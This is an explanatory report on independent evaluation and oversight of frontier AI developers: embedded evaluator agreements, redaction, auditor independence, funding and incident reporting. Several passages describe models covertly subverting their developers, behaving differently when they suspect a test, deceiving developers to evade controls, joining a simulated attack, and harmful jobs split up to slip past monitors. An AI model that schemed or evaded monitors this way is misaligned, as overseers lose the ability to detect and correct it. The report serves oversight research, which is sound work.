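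In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. Under Amodei's proposed terms, Anthropic could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

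OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that are broadly similar but differ in some important details. The table also draws on Apollo's further statements and OpenAI's description of the work, both quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

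| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI reviews and approves |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests of alignment are any good |
| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; monitoring systems; some researchers | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
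| What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm what staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

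METR's agreement gives it more freedom within a narrower area. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR will set its own priorities and can sample saved versions of the model, training records and the alarms that monitors raised. It has also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of the monitors.

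Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. The public should not count Goodfire as a check on OpenAI in the same sense as the other three.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment shows how an evaluator can turn broad access into a manageable piece of work. It starts from statements that a developer must be able to defend and then tries to confirm or refute each one. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on subversion, which means that a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. To continue safely, a developer should be able to make four claims:

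1. **Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.** An evaluator could take a random sample of training tasks and see whether a model scores higher by hiding what it did.
2. **Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.** An evaluator could repeat the company's tests, add harder ones, and see whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.
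3. **The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.** An evaluator could search logs and follow up alarms. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim.
4. **The company would detect reasoning that leads to subversion.** An evaluator could plant examples in the records and count how many the monitors catch.

The claims depend on each other, so an evaluator who can check only some of them may learn very little. Suppose the monitors catch 60% of attempts and a model has made two. The chance that both went unnoticed is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the monitors catch only 20%, the chance is 64%. A clean log therefore supports the third claim only if there is good evidence for the fourth.

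The second claim is also hard to establish alone. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in one of the company's experimental models, even though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

This approach lets a reader see exactly what the evaluator checked and where the evidence ran out. But the evaluator may look only at what the claims cover. For example, none of Apollo's four claims would lead it to ask whether a manager had overruled the safety team. METR's freedom to choose its own priorities should help it catch surprises in the training run, but not elsewhere in the company. It makes sense to use both approaches and to let evaluators follow leads outside the original plan.

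### Whether the access is enough

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

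OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the promise. Transluce, which has good reason to be polite to its host, says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. But he also thought people should be happy that the programme was happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

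It is harder to say how much access OpenAI should give. Companies have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator who works in the building may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Details of how a company contains its AI agents would help an attacker, or perhaps the agents themselves, get around those controls. A court can also order an evaluator to hand over its findings. A US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a security breach.

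Some of these risks are smaller than they seem. On-site access is often safer than remote access because the evaluator can use the company's own devices and nobody has to send passwords over the internet. Other industries protect secrets without keeping inspectors out. At least two government inspectors work permanently at every American nuclear plant, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar waiting period might make an evaluator less likely than an ordinary engineer to carry secrets to a competitor, since the engineer may be free to join one immediately.

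Slack is a more difficult case. Messages would show what staff really think about a safety problem, but they also contain personal information and commercial plans, and staff who know outsiders are reading may take sensitive conversations elsewhere. A reasonable compromise might be to let evaluators search the channels safety teams use and request access to others, with the company explaining any refusal in writing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that approach for access in general.

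### What redaction can hide

Companies have good reasons to remove some details, such as how to evade a monitor. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers routinely give software companies that time, often 90 days, and the delay does little harm if the deadline is firm.

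Removing evidence is more damaging, even if the conclusion stays. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from gaps in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A reader would learn that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

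The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of the terms. The main model behind the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, its public report could not include them. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would receive the full findings and may act on them, but other companies running similar models would not be warned.

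Some agreements could go further and include an exit clause that lets the company block a report altogether. This would distort the record across the industry. If four of ten assessments found serious problems and companies blocked two of those four reports, the public would see serious problems in two of eight reports, or 25%, when the true share was 40%. If companies had to disclose that each assessment took place, readers would at least know two reports were missing.

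METR has shown one way to make a company's influence on a review visible. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, it published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both have an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can judge whether METR changed its mind for good reasons.

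### Tiered reports and an outside referee

A company and its evaluator can use tiered reporting, in which the public gets the conclusions and as much evidence as is safe to publish, and a smaller group with a duty of confidentiality gets the rest. Transluce's agreement already has two tiers, the public and the board committee. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months, and think the most serious unresolved concerns should eventually go to a government body.

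That third tier is largely missing in the United States. Even the Illinois act gives officials only the redacted report. A full copy would let them check whether the redactions were justified. Companies would worry about leaks and public records requests, so a law creating this tier would need to exempt the reports from such requests and punish officials who disclosed them.

Someone also has to settle disagreements between the evaluator and the company. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to its contact person, then to executives and the board committee, all of whom belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal and will serve developers better than anyone else.

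The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, offers a different model. Researchers who want a platform's internal data to study risks to society apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator then sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.

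Under an equivalent procedure for AI, a company could still cite trade secrets, but it would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the evaluator read a file on site, and someone else would decide whether that was good enough. The procedure would need to be faster than the European one, because a 30-day dispute would use up most of Transluce's six weeks. The European procedure also covers only data, and it is much harder for a regulator to make an engineer speak frankly than to make a company hand over a log.

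### What would settle the dispute

Nobody has measured how much evaluators miss when they have less access. A company could find out by planting 20 faults in a copy of its monitoring system and procedures, and asking two equally skilled teams to look for them. One team would work under terms like Apollo's, and the other would have the access of a senior employee. If the first team found 14 faults and the second found 15, the critics' complaints about Slack and approved interviewees would matter much less, but if the first team found only 5, the narrower terms would be hard to defend. Several companies would have to repeat the exercise, because a single result could reflect the choice of faults.

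Redaction is easier to test. A few people both sides trust could read the public version of a report, write down how serious they think the risks are, then read the full version and judge the risks again. If their judgements barely changed over a dozen reports, the redactions would be mostly harmless.

The companies' fear of leaks will take longer to test, because leaks may be rare. Ten assessments without a leak would still be compatible with a leak rate of one in four assessments, by the same calculation that limits what an auditor can conclude from a run of clean trials.

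## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Each of the six companies in the White House accord can pick its own outside auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the next contract to a competitor known to be more lenient.

An evaluator can depend on a company financially, socially or intellectually. The dependence is financial if the evaluator needs the company's fees, owns its shares or hopes to sell it other services. It is social if the evaluator's staff have worked beside the company's staff for months or would like a job there. It is intellectual if the evaluator has absorbed the company's view of which risks matter and how to test for them, which happens easily when both recruit from the same small circle of researchers.

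Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to deal with. An evaluator can sell its shares, and Kalkar and colleagues want people to stay out of a company's evaluation if they or a close relative hold equity in it. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they examine. American law has placed similar restrictions on financial auditors since 2002. They admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Embedded evaluators have a particular problem because the longer they stay, the better they understand the company's systems and the more they may come to think like its staff. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would have to learn those systems from scratch.

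Credit rating is a well-known case in which company-paid checking failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors trusted the ratings, including those of securities backed by risky mortgages. The crisis had many causes, so on its own it is weak evidence against company-paid checking. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a closer comparison, between an agency paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

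### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised trial that changed who chose and paid the auditors. It is the strongest evidence available on this question, although it did not involve AI.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards much like the independence rules in the new American state laws. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out.

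The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
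4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of particle readings as just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

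The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

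The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. For example, without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, and without re-checks, a plant could pay the auditor on the side. Reported pollution jumped when the trial began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that these payments mattered, but the researchers did not randomise when they began.

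### How much of this carries over to AI

The basic incentive is the same in AI evaluation, and the trial makes it hard to argue that certificates and codes of conduct are enough. But three features of the Gujarat scheme would be difficult to reproduce.

The colleges could check an auditor's reading by taking the same measurement at the same chimney. Evaluators can similarly check a benchmark result by rerunning the benchmark on the same version of the model. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a company's safety team has enough authority, and no measurement can settle who is right. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion on such questions might only encourage them to give conventional answers.

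Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If six frontier developers each had two audits a year, re-checking 20% would mean two or three re-checks a year, too few to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. With so few audits, regulators could afford to repeat at least part of every one, and probably should.

The third feature is the threat of punishment. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if truthful reports would cost them more than cleaning up. Because the White House accord carries no penalties, honest reports under it might change behavior less than they did in Gujarat.

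### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the longest-running test of compulsory audits for AI. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare outcomes by race and gender every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law sets no minimum standard of fairness, so using a tool with a very poor score does not violate it.

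For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The missing audits did not prove that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Other employers might use no such tool, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer without a visible audit is breaking the law.

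An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The study puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. This may help explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The pattern looks a little like the readings just under the limit in Gujarat. But vendors may have adjusted their tools to pass, or the tools may have been fair. Nobody repeated the audits, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

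Later research found more audits, but the overall findings changed little. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers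 did not disclose that they used AI. The website AI Audits USA reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

Paying the auditors from a central pool would not have fixed most of this, because the employers that mattered most may never have hired an auditor. An AI audit scheme therefore has to prevent companies from deciding whether they need an audit, as well as from choosing the auditor. The Illinois act is better in this respect, because it uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers need an audit.

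### Who pays AI evaluators now

The most prominent company-paid arrangement is between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

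Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, which is an advantage over a small evaluator with one big client. But it has another interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help other businesses adopt Claude, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). A damning report from Faculty could hurt a product that Accenture, its parent company, is helping to sell.

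Anthropic acknowledged in the September announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for independence, including that the evaluator hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear how Accenture's business with Claude fits with the criterion on financial and operational dependence.

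The same update announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and has long refused payment from the companies it evaluates. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but METR still needs the companies to give it access, and it accepts free computing, as it did from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It would also be hard to fund regular audits of a whole industry through donations, and donors have their own opinions and investments.

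Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from rules favouring accredited assessors, but the objection is correct. A company can also get a favourable report from a strict auditor by agreeing on a narrow scope, so it matters who sets the scope as well as who pays.

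### Other ways to choose and pay

The main alternatives take the choice of evaluator away from the company, but most of them still use its money.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An independent administrator | All the companies covered, through compulsory fees | No |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that join, through fees | Yes |
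| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator | The company under review | No |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | Yes, unless the law requires insurance |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund. A law would make companies pay fees in advance, based on how much evaluation their systems needed. A fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators could help govern, would invite licensed evaluators to submit plans. It would reject evaluators that lacked the necessary skills or security, and compare costs only among the rest. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator for finishing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

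Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting systems and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve is the nearest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat, except that documented warning signs would trigger the spending. Spending some of it on random checks would also be worthwhile, because a lenient evaluator may leave no warning signs.

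The fees need not be large. If an evaluation costs $3 million and each of six developers has two a year, the annual cost would be $36 million. Adding a 25% reserve would bring the total to $45 million, or $7.5 million per developer. For comparison, Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture.

Building the institutions is harder, because the fund needs legislation, an administrator and a body to license evaluators, and none of these exists yet. Kalkar and colleagues model the compulsory fee partly on the one that funds the American oversight board for financial auditors, but that fee pays only for the board, and listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An administrator would also have great influence over a small profession, since an evaluator it disliked would have few other customers. Kalkar and colleagues all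 belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, so they have an interest in how such money is distributed.

Companies could set up a weaker version without waiting for Congress. Meta funds the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take the money back after an unwelcome decision, but the board will eventually need Meta to add more money.

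The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal is partly a response to Supreme Court decisions that have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If agencies can no longer be trusted as neutral technical experts, Congress can still have them oversee private auditors.

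The fees would be opt-in, which should make the scheme easier to pass. But a company that expected a bad report could stay out, much as New York's employers can. Companies might find it hard to stay out if large customers or government buyers insisted that they join. The government would also oversee the clearinghouse, so a White House that wanted to protect a favoured company could pressure the people who assign that company's auditors.

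**Review ordered by a regulator.** Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. In a similar system for AI, the regulator would identify a concern, set the scope, appoint an evaluator and bill the developer. This needs no permanent fund, and it directs expensive expertise to the companies that seem to need it.

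This method starts only once the regulator suspects something, so it would work better as an addition to regular audits than as a replacement. It also reverses the evaluator's incentive without removing it, since a reviewer who wants the regulator's next appointment may be tempted to find the fault that the regulator expects. The regulator also needs legal powers, which the EU's AI Office has and the American testing centre lacks.

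**Insurers as buyers.** An insurer that covers a developer's liability can lose money if it believes a lenient report, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. This market is starting to form around AI agents. AIUC, which insures them, and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, have announced a joint offering that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests.

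Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, and a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000. The insurer would not pay $2 million for an evaluation that removed the risk, even though the public would gain five times that amount. Insurers can also exclude the worst risks, and they have no particular reason to publish what their evaluators find.

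For frontier developers, a compulsory pooled fund seems the best long-term arrangement, because it is closest to the one that worked in Gujarat and companies could not opt out. It would do little to reduce social or intellectual dependence, though an administrator could reduce both by choosing evaluators with different backgrounds. Until a law requires such a fund, companies could at least let someone else choose their evaluator from a list of qualified candidates, and publish the fees they pay and any other business they have with the evaluator.

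### Evidence that would settle the matter

Nobody has yet shown that AI evaluators favour the companies that pay them. Audits of hiring tools would be a good way to test this, because there are enough employers for a randomised trial. A city could assign auditors from a central pool to half of the employers that need an audit and let the other half choose their own. A separate team would then repeat every audit from the original records. If false passes were as common as in Gujarat and fell by as much, about 50 audits in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. If both groups turned out equally accurate, the problem would be too small to justify the cost of a pooled fund.

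There are too few frontier developers for such a trial, but a second evaluator that the company did not choose could repeat each audit with the same access and the same version of the model. Disagreements due to skill or luck should go in both directions. Suppose that in 12 pairs of audits, a year's worth for six developers, the company's evaluator gave the more favourable report ten times. By chance alone, that would happen in ten or more pairs only about 2% of the time. The company's evaluators would have to know as little as possible about the repeats, since expecting a re-check might make them more honest.

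## What must be monitored after a check is done?

Even an independent evaluator can report only on the version it examined, and developers update their models often. A firm may also connect a model to a payment system, so that an error that once produced a bad paragraph can now send money to the wrong person. Schools may start using a tutoring program designed for adults. People also find new ways around safeguards, so a filter that once stopped every attack may begin to fail even though nobody has changed it.

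Kalkar and colleagues conclude that verification should continue after deployment and draw on data from incidents and real-world use. People disagree about whether regular checks are enough or monitoring must be continuous, and about who should get the data.

If a developer replaces a model every two months, an annual audit covers one version in six. When a fault appears at a random time between annual audits, the next audit that could find it is six months away on average. Quarterly audits would cut that average to about six weeks, at roughly four times the cost.

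The case for periodic checks is that they go deeper than continuous monitoring. An evaluator who visits once a year can interview staff, try new attacks and ask new questions. Continuous monitoring only picks up what someone has already decided to measure, usually with the company's own instruments. It can also collect a lot of data about the system's users.

One compromise is to repeat the check whenever something important changes, as Connecticut's pilot requires. This works for a new model or new training data, which the company knows about, but works badly when the users change or someone discovers a trick, because there is no update to report. Some observation between checks therefore seems necessary, and it takes three different forms.

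| Kind of monitoring | Who runs it | Where the data come from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider watching its own system | The company that offers the model or product | Conversation logs, automatic alarms, complaints | Stopping misuse and repairing faults |
| Incident reporting | A public authority | Reports that the law requires from companies, and tips from staff and the public | Responding to emergencies and learning which failures recur |
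| Ecosystem monitoring | Research groups, international organisations, government institutes | Company accounts, chip sales, surveys, news, test results | Deciding which rules are needed, and when |

### A million sessions a day

A large provider cannot have staff read every conversation, but it can use automatic detectors to flag suspicious ones for staff to review. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful, for instance because someone is preparing a cyberattack. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

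- Harmful sessions flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total flags: about 1,009, of which 0.9% are real
- Review at five minutes each: about 5,045 minutes, or 84 hours a day

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions but still raises 111 false alarms for every correct one, because harmless sessions are far more common than harmful ones. Reviewing the flags would take 11 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. A service with a billion sessions a day and the same rates would need more than 10,000 reviewers.

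The provider could make the detector less sensitive. If it then caught 60% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the rest, reviewers would get 106 flags, about nine hours' work, but the detector would miss four harmful sessions instead of one. Adding a second automatic detector may be a better option. Suppose it re-examines the 1,009 flags and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers then get about 58 flags, eight of them real, and need about five hours. The second detector saves much less time if it tends to wrongly flag the same harmless sessions as the first.

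A provider also can't easily tell whether a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions, because it doesn't see the ones the detector misses. Reading random unflagged sessions hardly helps. Only about one in a million is harmful, so by the rule of three a reviewer would have to read about three million for a 95% chance of finding one. Planting sessions known to be harmful and counting how many the detector flags is more practical, as Apollo Research proposed for monitors of AI agents. The planted sessions have to resemble real attacks, which may split a harmful job into several harmless-looking ones.

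Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy. In a year, the reviewers in this example would read about 365,000 conversations by people who had done nothing wrong, including novelists and nurses asking about poisons, to find about 3,300 harmful ones. Most people would probably accept that to prevent a biological attack, but perhaps not to catch spammers. A provider can limit the intrusion by hiding names and deleting logs quickly. But if it deletes them after 30 days and the police discover an attack after 60, nobody can find out what part the model played.

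An authority rarely needs to see the conversations. It could judge fairly well whether the monitoring works from the number of flags, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed and the share of planted sessions that the detector caught. An outside auditor could check those figures once or twice a year, which is a sensible way to combine continuous and periodic checks.

Logs don't record what a user did after closing the chat. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models therefore agree to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and business customers report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These outside sources matter even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer,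 where the developer has no logs.

### What companies must report

The law requires companies to report certain serious incidents to an authority. The main duties are in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU, high-risk systems | California, frontier models | New York, frontier models |
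|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | The same as in California |
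| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority, which informs the European Commission | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
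| What the public sees | Article 73 does not require publication | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

In both American states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The European definition is much wider. If a system wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, as MiDAS did in Michigan, that could count as a breach of fundamental rights in the EU, but the American laws would not cover it. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights must be reported in California or New York only if it results in death or injury.

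It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. There were no known injuries and no sign of $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the deception category. A company's lawyers could dispute each of its requirements: that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

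LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies in California don't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a substantial danger that has not yet led to an incident. Large developers do have to send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's shorter deadline is the difference people notice most. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls it a marked departure from the Californian act. When the reporting period begins may matter as much as its length. A company in California might say that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation was over, whereas in New York the period begins once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Hurried reports will be incomplete,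 but all three laws let companies add information later.

The contents of an incident report probably matter more than whether it arrives in three days or fifteen. California and New York ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. These details can alert the state to an incident, but they are too few for anyone to learn from it.

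The EU asks for much more about the riskiest general-purpose models, whose providers report to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code of practice requires a company to describe the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists a deadline of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

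act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says these reports should also cover related patterns from the company's own monitoring, including near misses. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than disasters. American pilots have been able to report theirs confidentially to NASA since 1976, but AI has no equally established system.

Unlike SB 53, Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Under Article 73, a company can still shut down a dangerous system, but it has to tell the authorities first if doing so might destroy evidence.

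### The first figures

No figures from these three laws are public yet. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect that day, and its first summary will follow a year later. In August 2026, California's state listing, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no summaries filed.

The EU will take longer because Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2026, covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that in late July the Commission had not published its final guidance on these reports, which was due a year earlier, and that several member states had not yet appointed supervisors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that some reports will go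 directly to the AI Office instead of national supervisors, when the same company or group of companies built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

A low incident count in California's first summary will be hard to interpret. There may have been few incidents, the definition may have excluded most of them, or companies may not have reported them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but they set penalties only for those with revenue above $500 million. Regular reporting was still uncommon when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Mountain View Voice cited research in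 which only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

The summary will not identify the models either, as the journalist Khari Johnson (2025) noted. Secrecy makes sense until the company fixes the flaw, but after that a hospital choosing between two models would want to know which one had failed. Officials can share the full reports with other parts of government, but both states exempt the reports from public records requests.

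### What the news leaves out

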